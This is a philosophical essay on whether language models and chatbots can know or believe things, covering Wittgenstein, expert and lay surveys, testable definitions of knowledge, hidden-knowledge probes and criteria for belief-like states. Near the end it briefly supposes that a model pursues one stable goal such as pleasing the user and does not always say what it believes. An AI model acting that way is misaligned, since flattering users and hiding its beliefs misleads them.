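The idea that a word has a home comes from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he advised philosophers to look at how people use a word in their shared activities, which he called language games. In one example, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings him one. Wittgenstein remarked that we say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think, though we also say it of dolls and spirits. Shanahan's caution about machines is in the same spirit. But Wittgenstein also observed that the grammar of "knows" is closely related to that of "can", which fits the view that reliable ability is enough for knowledge. His method does not rule out calling a machine a knower if it comes to take part in enough of the activities in which people use "know".

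Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, separates people from chatbots more sharply, using Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom's account of assertion. If Bob sends Alice to the wrong country, she can hold him to what he said, and he has to defend it or take it back. Fenoglio argues that a chatbot takes on no such commitments, so only people can decide whether its words are correct, and only people answer for the consequences. More powerful models would not change this, because his question is about a system's standing among people, which no test of its behaviour can show. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a standing. Requiring such commitments would be too strict a condition for using the word "know", however, because people say that a dog knows where its lead is without expecting the dog to defend the claim.

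The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised a different objection in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). Neuroscientists often write that the brain, or part of it, knows, believes or decides something. Bennett and Hacker think this makes no sense, because such verbs apply only to the whole animal. They call the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. In their view, a woman knows where the garden is but no part of her brain does, just as an aeroplane flies but its engine doesn't.

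The charge seems to apply to the bare model, which is a part of the chatbot. It applies even more clearly to "knowledge neurons", as Damai Dai and colleagues in 2022 called units in a network that seemed to be tied to particular facts. But someone could agree that the parts of a chatbot don't know anything and still think that the whole chatbot does. To rule that out, Bennett and Hacker also need Wittgenstein's claim that psychological verbs apply only to living creatures and things that behave like them. A chatbot talks much as people do but does little else that they do, and it is hard to say whether that makes it similar enough.

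Daniel Dennett replied that scientists who say part of the brain "knows" something are using the word in a reduced sense, and that this often helps them explain how the brain works. He also complained that Bennett and Hacker made claims about what people can sensibly say without investigating how people speak. The same complaint would apply to anyone who defends an ordinary use of "know" without checking how people use the word.

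### What philosophers and computer scientists say

Fierro and colleagues asked experts whether language models have knowledge now and whether they could have it in theory. In both groups, a larger share said yes to the second question.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Models have knowledge now | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Models could have knowledge in theory | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

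About 35% of each group answered neither yes nor no to the question about current models. They could instead say that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear, or that there was no fact of the matter. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things. But Fierro and colleagues deliberately left this question ambiguous, and "non-human" includes animals such as dogs.

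They suggest that the two groups disagree about models partly because they prefer different definitions of knowledge. Just over half of the computer scientists accepted that knowledge is simply true belief, while about half of the philosophers rejected this. But both groups were fairly favourable to a definition based on intellectual virtue, so their preferences overlapped a good deal.

The survey included only about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so the 11% of philosophers who said yes were about six people, and the near-tie among computer scientists was a difference of roughly one person. Fierro and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists, research groups and their own contacts, so the respondents may not be typical of either profession. They published the results in 2024, and respondents may have changed their minds as models improved.

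The wording is a bigger problem, because some respondents who gave opposite answers may not have disagreed. The answer options for current models were that they "have knowledge" or "do not have knowledge". Someone who agreed with Shanahan could choose the first because a network encodes knowledge, or the second because it doesn't know anything. The term "large language models" in the questions could also mean either the bare network or ChatGPT.

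### What other speakers say

Philosophers in the late 1960s and early 1970s argued about whether Albert, who gives the right date but thinks he is guessing, knows something he doesn't believe. They largely agreed that the answer depended on what English speakers would say, but disagreed about what speakers would say. *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (Rose and Schaffer 2012) describes the discussion as ending in stalemate.

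Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel later put the question to ordinary speakers, using five cases. In one, which resembled Albert's, Kate has memorised the date but panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left, and writes "1603" feeling that she can only guess. Across the five cases, most respondents said that the person knew, but only a minority said that the person believed.

Murray, Sytsma and Livengood (2013), in *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)*, ran four more studies and concluded that philosophers shouldn't assume that knowing something requires believing it. They proposed that, as people use the words, believing something requires mentally assenting to it, but knowing it doesn't. If they are right, "know" applies to machines more easily than "believe" does. A cash register doesn't mentally assent to anything, but that alone wouldn't make it wrong to say it knows the total.

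Rose and Schaffer replied that "believe" can mean either consciously thinking something or having it stored in one's mind. Kate doesn't consciously think that 1603 is the answer, but the information is stored in her mind and presumably guided her "guess". Her panic only masks the belief, as packing can keep a glass from breaking even though the glass is still fragile. When they reworded the surveys to bring out the second sense, the results reversed, and people's answers fitted the view that whoever knows something also believes it. *Belief through Thick and Thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2015) reported evidence that ordinary speakers distinguish two kinds of belief. Roughly, a thin belief is information that one takes to be true, while a thick belief also involves something like endorsing it. So the survey results depend on which kind of belief the questions bring to mind.

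In *Justified True Belief revisited*, a more recent experiment, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues asked 1,295 people in the United States whether a man called Steve knew various things about climate change and an invented astronomical phenomenon, the "Galactic Pulse". The stories varied how sure Steve was, how good his evidence was, and whether the claim was true. Steve's confidence mattered most. Making him uncertain reduced the share who said he knew by about 42 percentage points, while making the claim false reduced it by about 18. The quality of his evidence made almost no difference. More than half of participants said Steve knew something false if he was confident of it, and only about a quarter said he knew something true and well supported if he was unsure.

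These results are hard to combine into one rule. Steve's confidence made a large difference, but most people would say that Kate knew even though she had no confidence. Perhaps they gave her credit for having studied. None of these experiments involved a language model. The finding that most US adults credit ChatGPT with some consciousness suggests that many would also say it knows things, but this is a guess.

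### Whether usage can settle the question

If the majority decided what counts as knowledge, and people judged chatbots as they judged Steve in the experiment, then a chatbot that confidently but wrongly put Koraku-en in Kyoto would know that the garden is there. Hardly anyone in this debate would accept that. People who want "know" to stay close to its ordinary use must therefore mean its careful use, and they can't identify careful uses by counting how many people agree.

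Shanahan treats a figure of speech as harmless when no one takes it seriously enough to act on it. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, but no one asks the watch to get it right next time. People do ask a chatbot to try again, and Shanahan mentions that models reason better when users tell them to think step by step. He takes this as a reason for more caution, because a listener is more likely to take words like "know" literally when they are applied to a chatbot. But it also shows that users treat a chatbot in some of the ways they would treat someone who knows things, and that it responds in some of the right ways.

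Perhaps "know" has a thin sense, which requires only having information and being able to give it correctly, and a thick sense, which requires more. Alice's remark that both Bob and BOT knew the answer would then be true in the thin sense and false in the thick one. In the survey, 44% of the computer scientists and 33% of the philosophers thought that knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans.

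The alternative is that "know" has only one sense and that people use it loosely when they talk about machines. One sign of loose talk is that speakers take it back when pressed. A woman who says that her phone knows where she parked will probably admit, if asked whether it *really* knows, that it only recorded the location. She is less likely to take back a similar claim about her dog. Speakers asked the same question about a chatbot would probably disagree, as the experts did, and some would want to know more about how it works before answering. Ordinary use seems clear enough about phones and dogs, but it developed before chatbots existed and doesn't yet settle whether they know things.

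"Know" may acquire a sense that fits language models, just as "computer", which once meant a person who did calculations for a living, came to mean a machine. Shanahan allows that living with these systems may change how people use "believes" and "thinks", or may produce new words for what the systems do. He expects this to take time, and advises people to resist anthropomorphism until then. On his advice, a speaker can still say that a chatbot knows where Koraku-en is, but should be ready to explain how the chatbot produces the answer and whether it can check it, in case the listener has taken "knows" to mean what it would mean of a person.

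## Definitions of knowledge that can be tested on a model

If the ordinary meaning of "know" doesn't settle whether a chatbot knows where Koraku-en is, researchers can give the word a technical meaning and test whether the chatbot meets it. Physicists did something similar with "work", which in physics doesn't depend on how tiring a task is. An operational definition defines a term by the test that decides whether it applies. Anyone who accepts the definition can settle the question by running the test, though people may disagree about whether to accept the definition.

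Computer scientists gave "know" technical meanings long before chatbots existed. This section starts with two that show how much of the ordinary meaning a definition can leave out and still be useful.

### Newell's knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1980) asked what a system has when it has knowledge. He observed that AI researchers used "representation" almost as a technical term, for data structures and the operations on them, but used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever a representation has.

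Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from physical devices up through circuits and logic to programs. A programmer can ignore the electronics because the program level has its own parts and laws. Newell proposed another level above these, the knowledge level, at which the system is an agent with goals, knowledge and a body that can act. One law governs the agent's behaviour, which he called the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that an action would achieve one of its goals, it chooses that action.

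People often reason this way about each other. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has promised to come, we expect her to turn up, even though we don't know how her brain stores the address. Newell defines knowledge as a potential for producing action, and he assigns the question of how a system stores it to the program level.

This is close to Dennett's interpretationism, except that Newell thought the levels really exist in the machines and are not just a point of view. He also called the knowledge level an approximation, because nothing guarantees how much of a system's behaviour it will explain.

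Newell's idea suggests testing whether a system knows a fact by giving it a goal that it can reach only by using that fact. Suppose a user asks an agent system to book a hotel within walking distance of Koraku-en. If it books one in Okayama, and does equally well on other tasks that depend on the garden's location, it has the knowledge in Newell's sense. If it books one in Kyoto, it may lack the fact, or it may have been pursuing another goal, such as a low price. Because behaviour depends on both knowledge and goals, a tester has to assume something about the system's goals to learn anything about its knowledge.

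Newell's account is hard to apply to a bare model, because it is unclear whether the model has any goals. Newell thought it unclear in what sense a system can have knowledge if nobody can treat it as rational. A printed guidebook has no knowledge on his account, because it has no goals and takes no actions.

### A sensor that knows

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave a definition of knowledge that requires neither goals nor rationality. They wanted to formalize how designers of distributed systems reason about knowledge. These systems are networks of computers that work together by sending messages. For example, a computer sends a packet of data and keeps a copy in case the packet gets lost. When an acknowledgement comes back, the designer says that the sender now knows the packet has arrived, so it can safely delete the copy.

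They call one complete history of the network a run. At any time *t* in a run *r*, each processor has a view, which is whatever part of its own history the analyst chooses to count as available to it. The definition is:

processor *i* knows *p* at (*r*, *t*) if and only if *p* is true at every (*r′*, *t′*) where *i* has the same view as at (*r*, *t*)

A processor's view can be defined as its local state, the state it is in at that moment. The processor then knows *p* if *p* holds in every state of the whole system that is compatible with its local state.

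Suppose the pond in the garden has a sensor that reads "high" when the water is at least 50 centimetres deep and "low" when it isn't. A controller stores the latest reading and nothing else. To keep the example small, suppose that the system can be in only four states:

| State | Depth of water | Sensor | Controller stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 cm | working | low |
| B | 60 cm | working | high |
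| C | 70 cm | working | high |
| D | 30 cm | stuck | high |

We first assume that the sensor never sticks, so D can't happen. In state B the controller stores "high", which is compatible with B and C. The water is at least 50 centimetres deep in both, so the controller knows that it is. The controller doesn't know that the water is 60 centimetres deep, because in C it is 70.

If the sensor sometimes sticks on "high", state D becomes possible. The controller then no longer knows in state B that the water is at least 50 centimetres deep, even though the sensor is working and its reading is correct. It still knows in state A that the water is shallow, because no other state puts "low" in its memory. An engineer could restore the lost knowledge by adding a second sensor, as long as the two never stick at the same time, because at least one of them would be working whenever both read "high".

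To apply the definition, the engineer needs only a list of the possible states and a record of what the controller stores in each. She doesn't have to decide whether the controller believes anything. Halpern and Moses point out that on their definition a processor can know things without being "aware" of them or doing any computation to obtain them. Someone who thinks it absurd to say a controller really knows anything about ponds can still use the definition to check whether the pump is safe.

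The definition has some odd consequences. A processor knows everything that follows from its view, however hard it would be to work out. If it holds an encrypted message that only one original text could have produced, it "knows" the original, even if no computer could recover it in a thousand years. The KK principle, which Williamson rejects for people, also holds for every processor. His argument relied on imprecise eyesight, so it doesn't apply to processors, whose views are either identical or different.

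Whether anything knows where the garden Koraku-en is depends on which states the analyst includes. If the garden is in Okayama in every state, every processor knows that it is, including the pond controller. Halpern and Moses accept that every processor knows any fact that is true throughout the system. If the analyst adds a state in which the garden is in Kyoto and all the training text is mistaken, a language model trained on that text would have the same weights in either case, so it doesn't know where the garden is. A person who read about the garden in a guidebook doesn't know either, because her copy could have contained a misprint.

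The definition gives clear answers for sensors but works badly for reading, probably because an engineer can list the ways a sensor fails, while nobody can list all the ways books and websites go wrong or say which are too far-fetched to count.

Halpern and Moses think the question of what "know" means has "no unique 'correct' answer", and that different definitions suit different applications. They suggest that for some purposes one might say a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in a designated part of its storage. By that standard the database knows where Koraku-en is and the bare model doesn't, since no part of its weights is set aside for facts.

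### Filling in the blank

An early and widely used test comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), in which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues say a model knows a fact if it correctly predicts the missing word in a sentence like "Dante was born in __". They took facts from databases in the form of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence), and turned each one into a sentence with the object missing.

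The best model tested was BERT-large, a network that Google researchers trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. For relations that pair each subject with exactly one object, such as a country and its capital, it did so 74.5% of the time. Ignoring the subject and always giving the most common answer for the relation would have scored 22% across all 41 relations, so some of BERT's correct answers may show only that it had learned what kind of answer usually fits.

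Some of BERT's failures hardly seem to be failures of knowledge. Asked to complete "English bulldog is a subclass of __", it put "dogs" first, which was marked wrong because the expected answer was "dog". For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, it gave "Labour" when the expected answer was "Labor". Asked where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, it gave Rome and Florence almost the same score, with Rome, the wrong answer, slightly ahead. The test counts this near miss the same as a wild guess.

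A bigger difficulty is that one fact can be phrased in many ways. Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence pattern for each relation and found that other patterns sometimes gave better results and sometimes worse. They concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared this with a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing when a user asks for "is-working-for", although it holds the information. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that researchers raised BERT's scores considerably by using a varied set of prompts.

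The comparison with a database is reasonable when a model does badly on an unusual wording, but less convincing when the model gives a definite wrong answer. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is __" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with "Hamburg". A database returns nothing when it doesn't recognise a query, whereas this model has given two incompatible answers. Counting only the best wording would credit it with knowing the capital, but a model will get some facts right by luck if it is tested on enough wordings. It would be too harsh to count only the worst wording, since people also have trouble with oddly worded questions.

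Researchers also tested whether models change their answers when a change in wording should matter, and keep them when it shouldn't. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze, in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), added a negation to each of the test sentences. In other versions they put a misleading word in front, as if one wrote "Kyoto? Koraku-en is in the city of __". A person who knows where the garden is wouldn't answer "Kyoto" just because the word came first. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT's accuracy fell sharply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements, though further training made models much more robust.

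BERT is long out of date, and people now test models by asking them questions directly. But a tester still has to decide how many wordings of each question to try and what to conclude when the answers differ.

### Five definitions

Fierro and colleagues thought computer scientists had been choosing their tests for knowledge by what seemed intuitively reasonable, so they turned each of five philosophical accounts of knowledge into a definition that someone could apply to a language model.

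The definitions rely on two notions of belief. A model believes *p*, written B*p*, if it gives *p* high confidence compared with the alternatives. For instance, it might be much more confident that Koraku-en is in Okayama than that it is in Kyoto or Tokyo. The stronger notion, B⁺*p*, requires that

1. the model believes *p*;
2. it believes every *q* that *p* implies; and
3. it believes no *q* that implies that *p* is false.

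With this notation, the five definitions are roughly as follows.

| Knowledge as | The model knows *p* if and only if | Philosopher |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* ∧ B⁺*p* | Crispin Sartwell |
| Justified true belief | *p* ∧ B*p* ∧ (the model, or its inference to *p*, is partly interpretable) | Robert Nozick |
| A basic state | *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank" | Timothy Williamson |
| Intellectual virtue | *p* ∧ B*p* ∧ (only truthfulness motivates the cause of the belief) | Linda Zagzebski |
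| Successful prediction | probably (*p* ∧ B⁺*p*), and probably (*q* ∧ B⁺*q*) for each relevant *q* that believing *p* leads one to believe | J. L. Austin |

The predictive definition relaxes the one for true belief. It covers only consequences relevant to *p* or to some task, and it allows occasional failures. To formalize this, Fierro and colleagues suggest a threshold, such as 0.95, for the probability that the model believes a consequence of *p*.

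Requiring the model to believe every consequence of *p* would rule out knowledge in people too. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows whether White can, so on a strict reading of the definition no chess player knows the rules. Fierro and colleagues sensibly recommend testing a large enough sample of consequences. This leaves open how obvious a consequence must be before missing it counts against a model.

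### The platypus

To compare the definitions, Fierro and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that they are, and that they have fur, as one would expect of a mammal. It answered no when asked whether mammals lay eggs, and yes when asked whether platypuses do.

Fierro and colleagues combined the last two answers into the belief that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't. This implies that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the third condition for B⁺. On the definition of knowledge as true belief, it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals.

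If knowledge is defined as justified true belief, the model knows that the platypus is a mammal. When Fierro and colleagues asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model described what makes an animal a mammal, went through the features of the platypus and concluded correctly. They checked the steps and accepted them as a justification, though correct steps don't prove that the model used them to reach its answer. The model also counts as knowing on the predictive definition, because its belief that mammals don't lay eggs is usually right.

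The other two definitions gave no useful result. If being in the "knowledge bank" just means that the model can state the proposition, the model obviously passes, and Fierro and colleagues recommend using a different definition. For intellectual virtue, they propose tracing an answer to training data and showing that the model can distinguish reliable from unreliable data, but they didn't try this on the platypus example.

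So the same few answers count as knowledge on some definitions and not on others. But it is doubtful that the model's beliefs contradict each other, because "Mammals do not lay eggs" is a generic, a general statement that tolerates exceptions. Similarly, someone who believes that dogs have four legs can also believe that her own dog has three, without concluding that he isn't a dog.

The model's answers contradict each other only if one of them means that *no* mammal lays eggs. Its step-by-step explanation suggests otherwise, since it states that most other mammals give birth to live young and that monotremes, the group that includes the platypus, are mammals that lay eggs. But its earlier definition of a mammal listed live birth as a key characteristic and contrasted it with laying eggs. A further question, such as whether any mammals lay eggs, would have helped to settle the meaning. Many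 zoologists would probably give the same short answers if they weren't expecting a trick, and it would be strange to conclude that they don't know what a platypus is.

Fierro and colleagues accept that the general statement is true most of the time, but they use this only to explain why the model passes the predictive test. It is also a reason to doubt that the model failed the stricter test. Their wider point still holds, because a model would clearly contradict itself if it said that Koraku-en is in Okayama and then that no garden in Okayama begins with K.

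### Whether the definitions fit the philosophers

Several of the definitions fit poorly with the philosophers they are named after, most clearly Nozick. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he proposed that a person knows *p* if *p* is true, she believes it, she wouldn't believe it if it were false, and she would still believe it if it were true in slightly different circumstances. This "tracking" of the truth took the place of the justification that other philosophers required, so he didn't define knowledge as justified true belief. It also suggests a quite different test for a model, which is to check whether its answer would have been different if the fact had been different.

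Calling knowledge a basic state fits Williamson's view, but the definition named after him doesn't require *p* to be true. Fierro and colleagues say in an appendix that the usual principle that whatever is known is true would not apply to it. Williamson insists on that principle, and his argument against KK, for example, depends on it. Fierro and colleagues trace the idea of a store of known propositions to Jerry Fodor, not Williamson. Fodor wrote about mental states as if they were sentences in a box. In their survey, 84% of the philosophers disagreed with this definition, but because it differs from Williamson's view, that result tells us little about what they think of his view.

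Austin's essay *Other Minds* (1946) is mainly about what people do when they say "I know". He compared it to "I promise", because in both cases the speaker gives others her word and they are entitled to rely on it. He also thought a claim to know needs only enough support for the purpose at hand. Someone who says a bird is a goldfinch should be able to rule out other likely birds, but needn't prove that it isn't stuffed. The emphasis on relevance may come from this. But Austin didn't define knowledge as belief that leads to correct predictions, and he warned in the same essay against treating ordinary statements about things as predictions that the future can always refute.

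The definition based on Zagzebski requires only a true belief with the right motive. It omits her requirement that a person reach the truth *because* of their intellectual virtue. An honest investigator who reasons carefully from forged evidence and happens to be right would therefore satisfy the definition, although Zagzebski devised her account partly to exclude such luck.

The definitions can still be useful, because a test can be good no matter who thought of it. But if a model passes the "Nozick" test, that isn't evidence that Nozick would have said the model knows anything.

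### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, wanted a definition that doesn't depend on the one answer a model happens to give. Their idea is to list plausible answers to a question, some correct and some wrong, and to give each a score using information from the model. They then form every possible pair of one correct and one wrong answer. The degree to which the model knows the answer to a question *q* is the share of pairs that it ranks the right way round:

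K(*q*) = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The degree to which a model knows a fact is the average of K(*q*) over all the ways of wording the question. If that average is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly.

The scores can be external or internal. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to words, such as the probability that it would answer the question with "Okayama". An internal score can also use the activity inside the network. To compute an internal score, Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe to predict from this activity whether an answer is correct.

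Here is how it works with invented numbers. A user asks where Koraku-en is, and the list contains two correct answers and three wrong ones:

| Answer | Correct? | External score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | no | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Okayama | yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Tokyo | no | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Kanazawa | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Okayama City | yes | 0.02 | 0.70 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. By the external score, "Okayama" scores above Tokyo and Kanazawa but below Kyoto, and "Okayama City" scores below all three. The model gets two of the six pairs right, so K is about 0.33. If it got four right with a reworded question, the average over the two wordings would be 0.5. By the internal score, both correct answers score above all three wrong ones, so K is 1. The chatbot's most likely answer is "Kyoto", even though something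 in the network distinguishes the right city from the wrong ones.

Gekhman and colleagues call this kind of gap hidden knowledge. They looked for it in three models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

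The internal score was higher than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it was 40% higher than the best external score, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Part of the gap resembles a familiar one in people, who may fail to recall a city's name but recognise it when they hear it. The models were also better at recognising a correct answer than at producing it, and the best external score came from showing them an answer and asking whether it was true. But the probe scored higher still, and it has no close equivalent in people.

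### Whose knowledge the probe finds

In one real example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. K was 3/8 by that external score, but 8/8, which counts as perfect knowledge, by the probe's score.

The probe ranked the answers perfectly but gave every one of them a probability of being correct below 0.5. It gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, barely more than the 0.065 it gave "BMW Group". A person in that position would say that she was inclined towards Volvo but didn't know. The definition counts only the order of the scores, so it can't distinguish a settled view from a slight leaning.

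Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the possibility that the knowledge belongs to the probe. They trained the probe on other questions and made sure that it couldn't pick up the tested facts during training. A simple linear classifier also has little room to store facts. The information must therefore come from the network, but it is less clear whether the model knows the fact if its output never reflects that information.

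The two older definitions give different answers. For Newell, knowledge is a potential for producing action, so information that never affects what a system does is hardly knowledge. Halpern and Moses consider only what a processor's state rules out, whether or not the processor uses that information. "Hidden information" would have been a more cautious name than "hidden knowledge", and the finding would still be important. Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest raised the models' average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and Gekhman and colleagues estimate that it would have reached 32% if the models had been able to produce the correct answers in the first place.

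The study has other limits. Although the definition averages over different wordings, Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording for each question, to save computing time. They therefore didn't measure sensitivity to wording, which caused so much trouble for the fill-in-the-blank test. They also didn't check related facts, such as whether a model that can name Paris as the capital of France can also say that Paris is in France. They studied small models, so the size of the gap in the largest current models is unknown.

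### Whether a test measures knowledge or a proxy

Many philosophers will say that all of these tests measure something that usually accompanies knowledge, rather than knowledge itself. When BERT did well, Petroni and colleagues warned that it might not have done so "for the right reasons", since it could have learned which names tend to occur together. A simpler case is the database in the running example, which would fill in "Okayama" every time if given a few lines of code to turn a blank into a query. Most people would still deny that it knows where the garden is.

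The usual reply, as in Cappelen and Dever's argument about students, is that we have only tests to go on with people too, so it seems arbitrary to demand more from a chatbot. This is a good reason to treat tests as evidence of knowledge, but not to define knowledge as passing them. A teacher who learns that a student copied his answers stops believing that he knew them, although his mark hasn't changed. She couldn't do that if knowing the answers just meant getting the mark. Similarly, early thermometers filled with different liquids gave slightly different readings, and scientists asked which was closest to the real temperature. That question would have made no sense if each instrument had defined its own temperature.

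How much a test result shows also depends on who takes the test. A driving examiner can watch someone drive for half an hour and infer that she can cope with roads and weather he hasn't seen her drive in, because he knows roughly which abilities tend to occur together in human drivers. Similarly, if someone can tell a friend that Koraku-en is in Okayama, we can safely assume that she won't say it is in Kyoto when the question is reworded. Testers can't yet assume this about a language model. They have to check rewordings of the question and consequences of the answer one by one, and they should use questions that are unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

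## Whether a model's answers rest on beliefs

On most accounts of knowledge, knowing something requires believing it, so a system without beliefs would know nothing, however reliable its answers were. A person who says that Koraku-en is in Okayama normally says so because she believes it, but a chatbot might produce the same words without believing anything.

The rival positions set different standards for belief, so people who agree about how well a chatbot answers can still disagree about whether it believes its answers. An interpretationist credits a chatbot with beliefs if doing so makes its behaviour easy to predict, and Paul requires only "instrumental belief". Searle and Smithies require a connection with conscious thought, while Shanahan requires an ability to revise beliefs in response to the world.

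### Knowledge without belief

A minority of philosophers think a person can know something she doesn't believe. Radford held this about Albert, the examinee who thinks he is guessing, and many ordinary speakers agree. David Lewis reached the same view from his definition of knowledge. In *Elusive Knowledge* (1996), he proposed that someone knows a proposition if her evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those we are properly ignoring. The definition doesn't mention belief, and Lewis accepted that a timid student may know an answer without being confident of it.

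If the minority is right, showing that a chatbot has no beliefs wouldn't show that it knows nothing. But Albert lacks only one belief, about a date, and has countless others. The claim that something could know facts without having any beliefs at all goes much further. Also, Lewis used "evidence" to mean a person's perceptual experience and memory, so anyone who applied his definition to a chatbot would have to say what takes their place.

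### Four criteria for a belief-like state

You can find out what a person believes by offering her bets. If she prefers a bet that pays a dollar if Koraku-en is in Okayama to one that pays a dollar if it is in Kyoto, she presumably thinks Okayama is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a person.

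Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the network for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to determine its output. They give four criteria for calling such a state belief-like, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly marks true sentences as true, on subjects where the model ought to be right | Comparing the state with settled facts |
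| Coherence | The state fits together across rewordings, negations and combinations of sentences | Testing groups of logically related sentences |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading the state works for every subject | Trying a method that works for cities on numbers or people |
| Use | The state guides what the model outputs | Altering the state and checking whether the output changes to match |

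Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so well. If a model tracked truth badly and this didn't affect its performance, calling the state a belief would explain nothing. They concede that requiring only reasonable beliefs might be better philosophy, since a model trained on carefully chosen lies could reasonably believe many falsehoods. They prefer accuracy because it is much easier to test.

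A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it detects truth, because other properties correlate with truth in any practical set of test sentences. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that used a network's activity to classify sentences as true or false quite accurately. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected something other than truth. Millière and Buckner suggest it might have been whether a sentence was a simple, positive one of the kind found on Wikipedia.

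Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state shouldn't mark both "it is even" and "it is odd" as true. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what is true in an imaginary world, such as that of a well-constructed novel, would also be coherent.

Because those probes failed, a researcher whose probe classifies a network's activity as "true" has more work to do before she can call the result a belief. The failure doesn't show that models lack beliefs, since a better probe might find a state that the first ones missed.

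### Representing the world and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question into whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether models have stable dispositions to act on those states. Unlike Cappelen and Dever, they start from existing theories of the mind and check whether models satisfy them.

Some philosophers argue that models represent the world by the standards of several theories at once. On their view, a model's internal states carry information, affect its output, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they are about, and owe their role to training, which is a process of selection. Part of the evidence comes from an experiment with a model trained on Othello games. An Othello game can open in four ways, and when researchers left one of these out of the training data, the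 model did just as well in games that began that way, so it can't simply have memorised the games.

They also cite work from 2025 that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from a prompt to its answer. The model answered some factual questions by combining facts it had stored separately. For many concepts, the same internal features were active whether the text was in English, French or Chinese. This matters because a belief shouldn't depend on one sentence or language, since a Japanese speaker and an English speaker can believe the same thing about where the Koraku-en garden is.

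But believing something takes more than representing it. According to Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that thing and one's other beliefs were true. A visitor who wants to see Koraku-en and believes it is in Okayama will tend to take a train to Okayama. On this view, nothing can have beliefs without having desires.

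A chatbot acts mostly by producing text. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this does not rule out beliefs, since a person whose whole life was confined to text could still have them, and that is surely right. They find coding agents more impressive, because these agents break a large task into steps, run tests and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is a bug in a certain file and wants to fix it. But the user sets the agent's goal, and the agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last.

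Some think the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs is that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. If a chatbot says on Monday that the Koraku-en garden is in Okayama and on Tuesday that it is in Kyoto, two agents have disagreed and neither has contradicted itself. This reply preserves the idea that models have beliefs, but it fits poorly with how people talk. Someone who says that ChatGPT knows where the garden is means ChatGPT in general, not the agent in one conversation.

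The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. This could be true, but the same reply could explain away any inconsistency. To test it, a researcher would need a way to find out what the model believes apart from what it says, which is the purpose of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether models have stable dispositions is still an open question.

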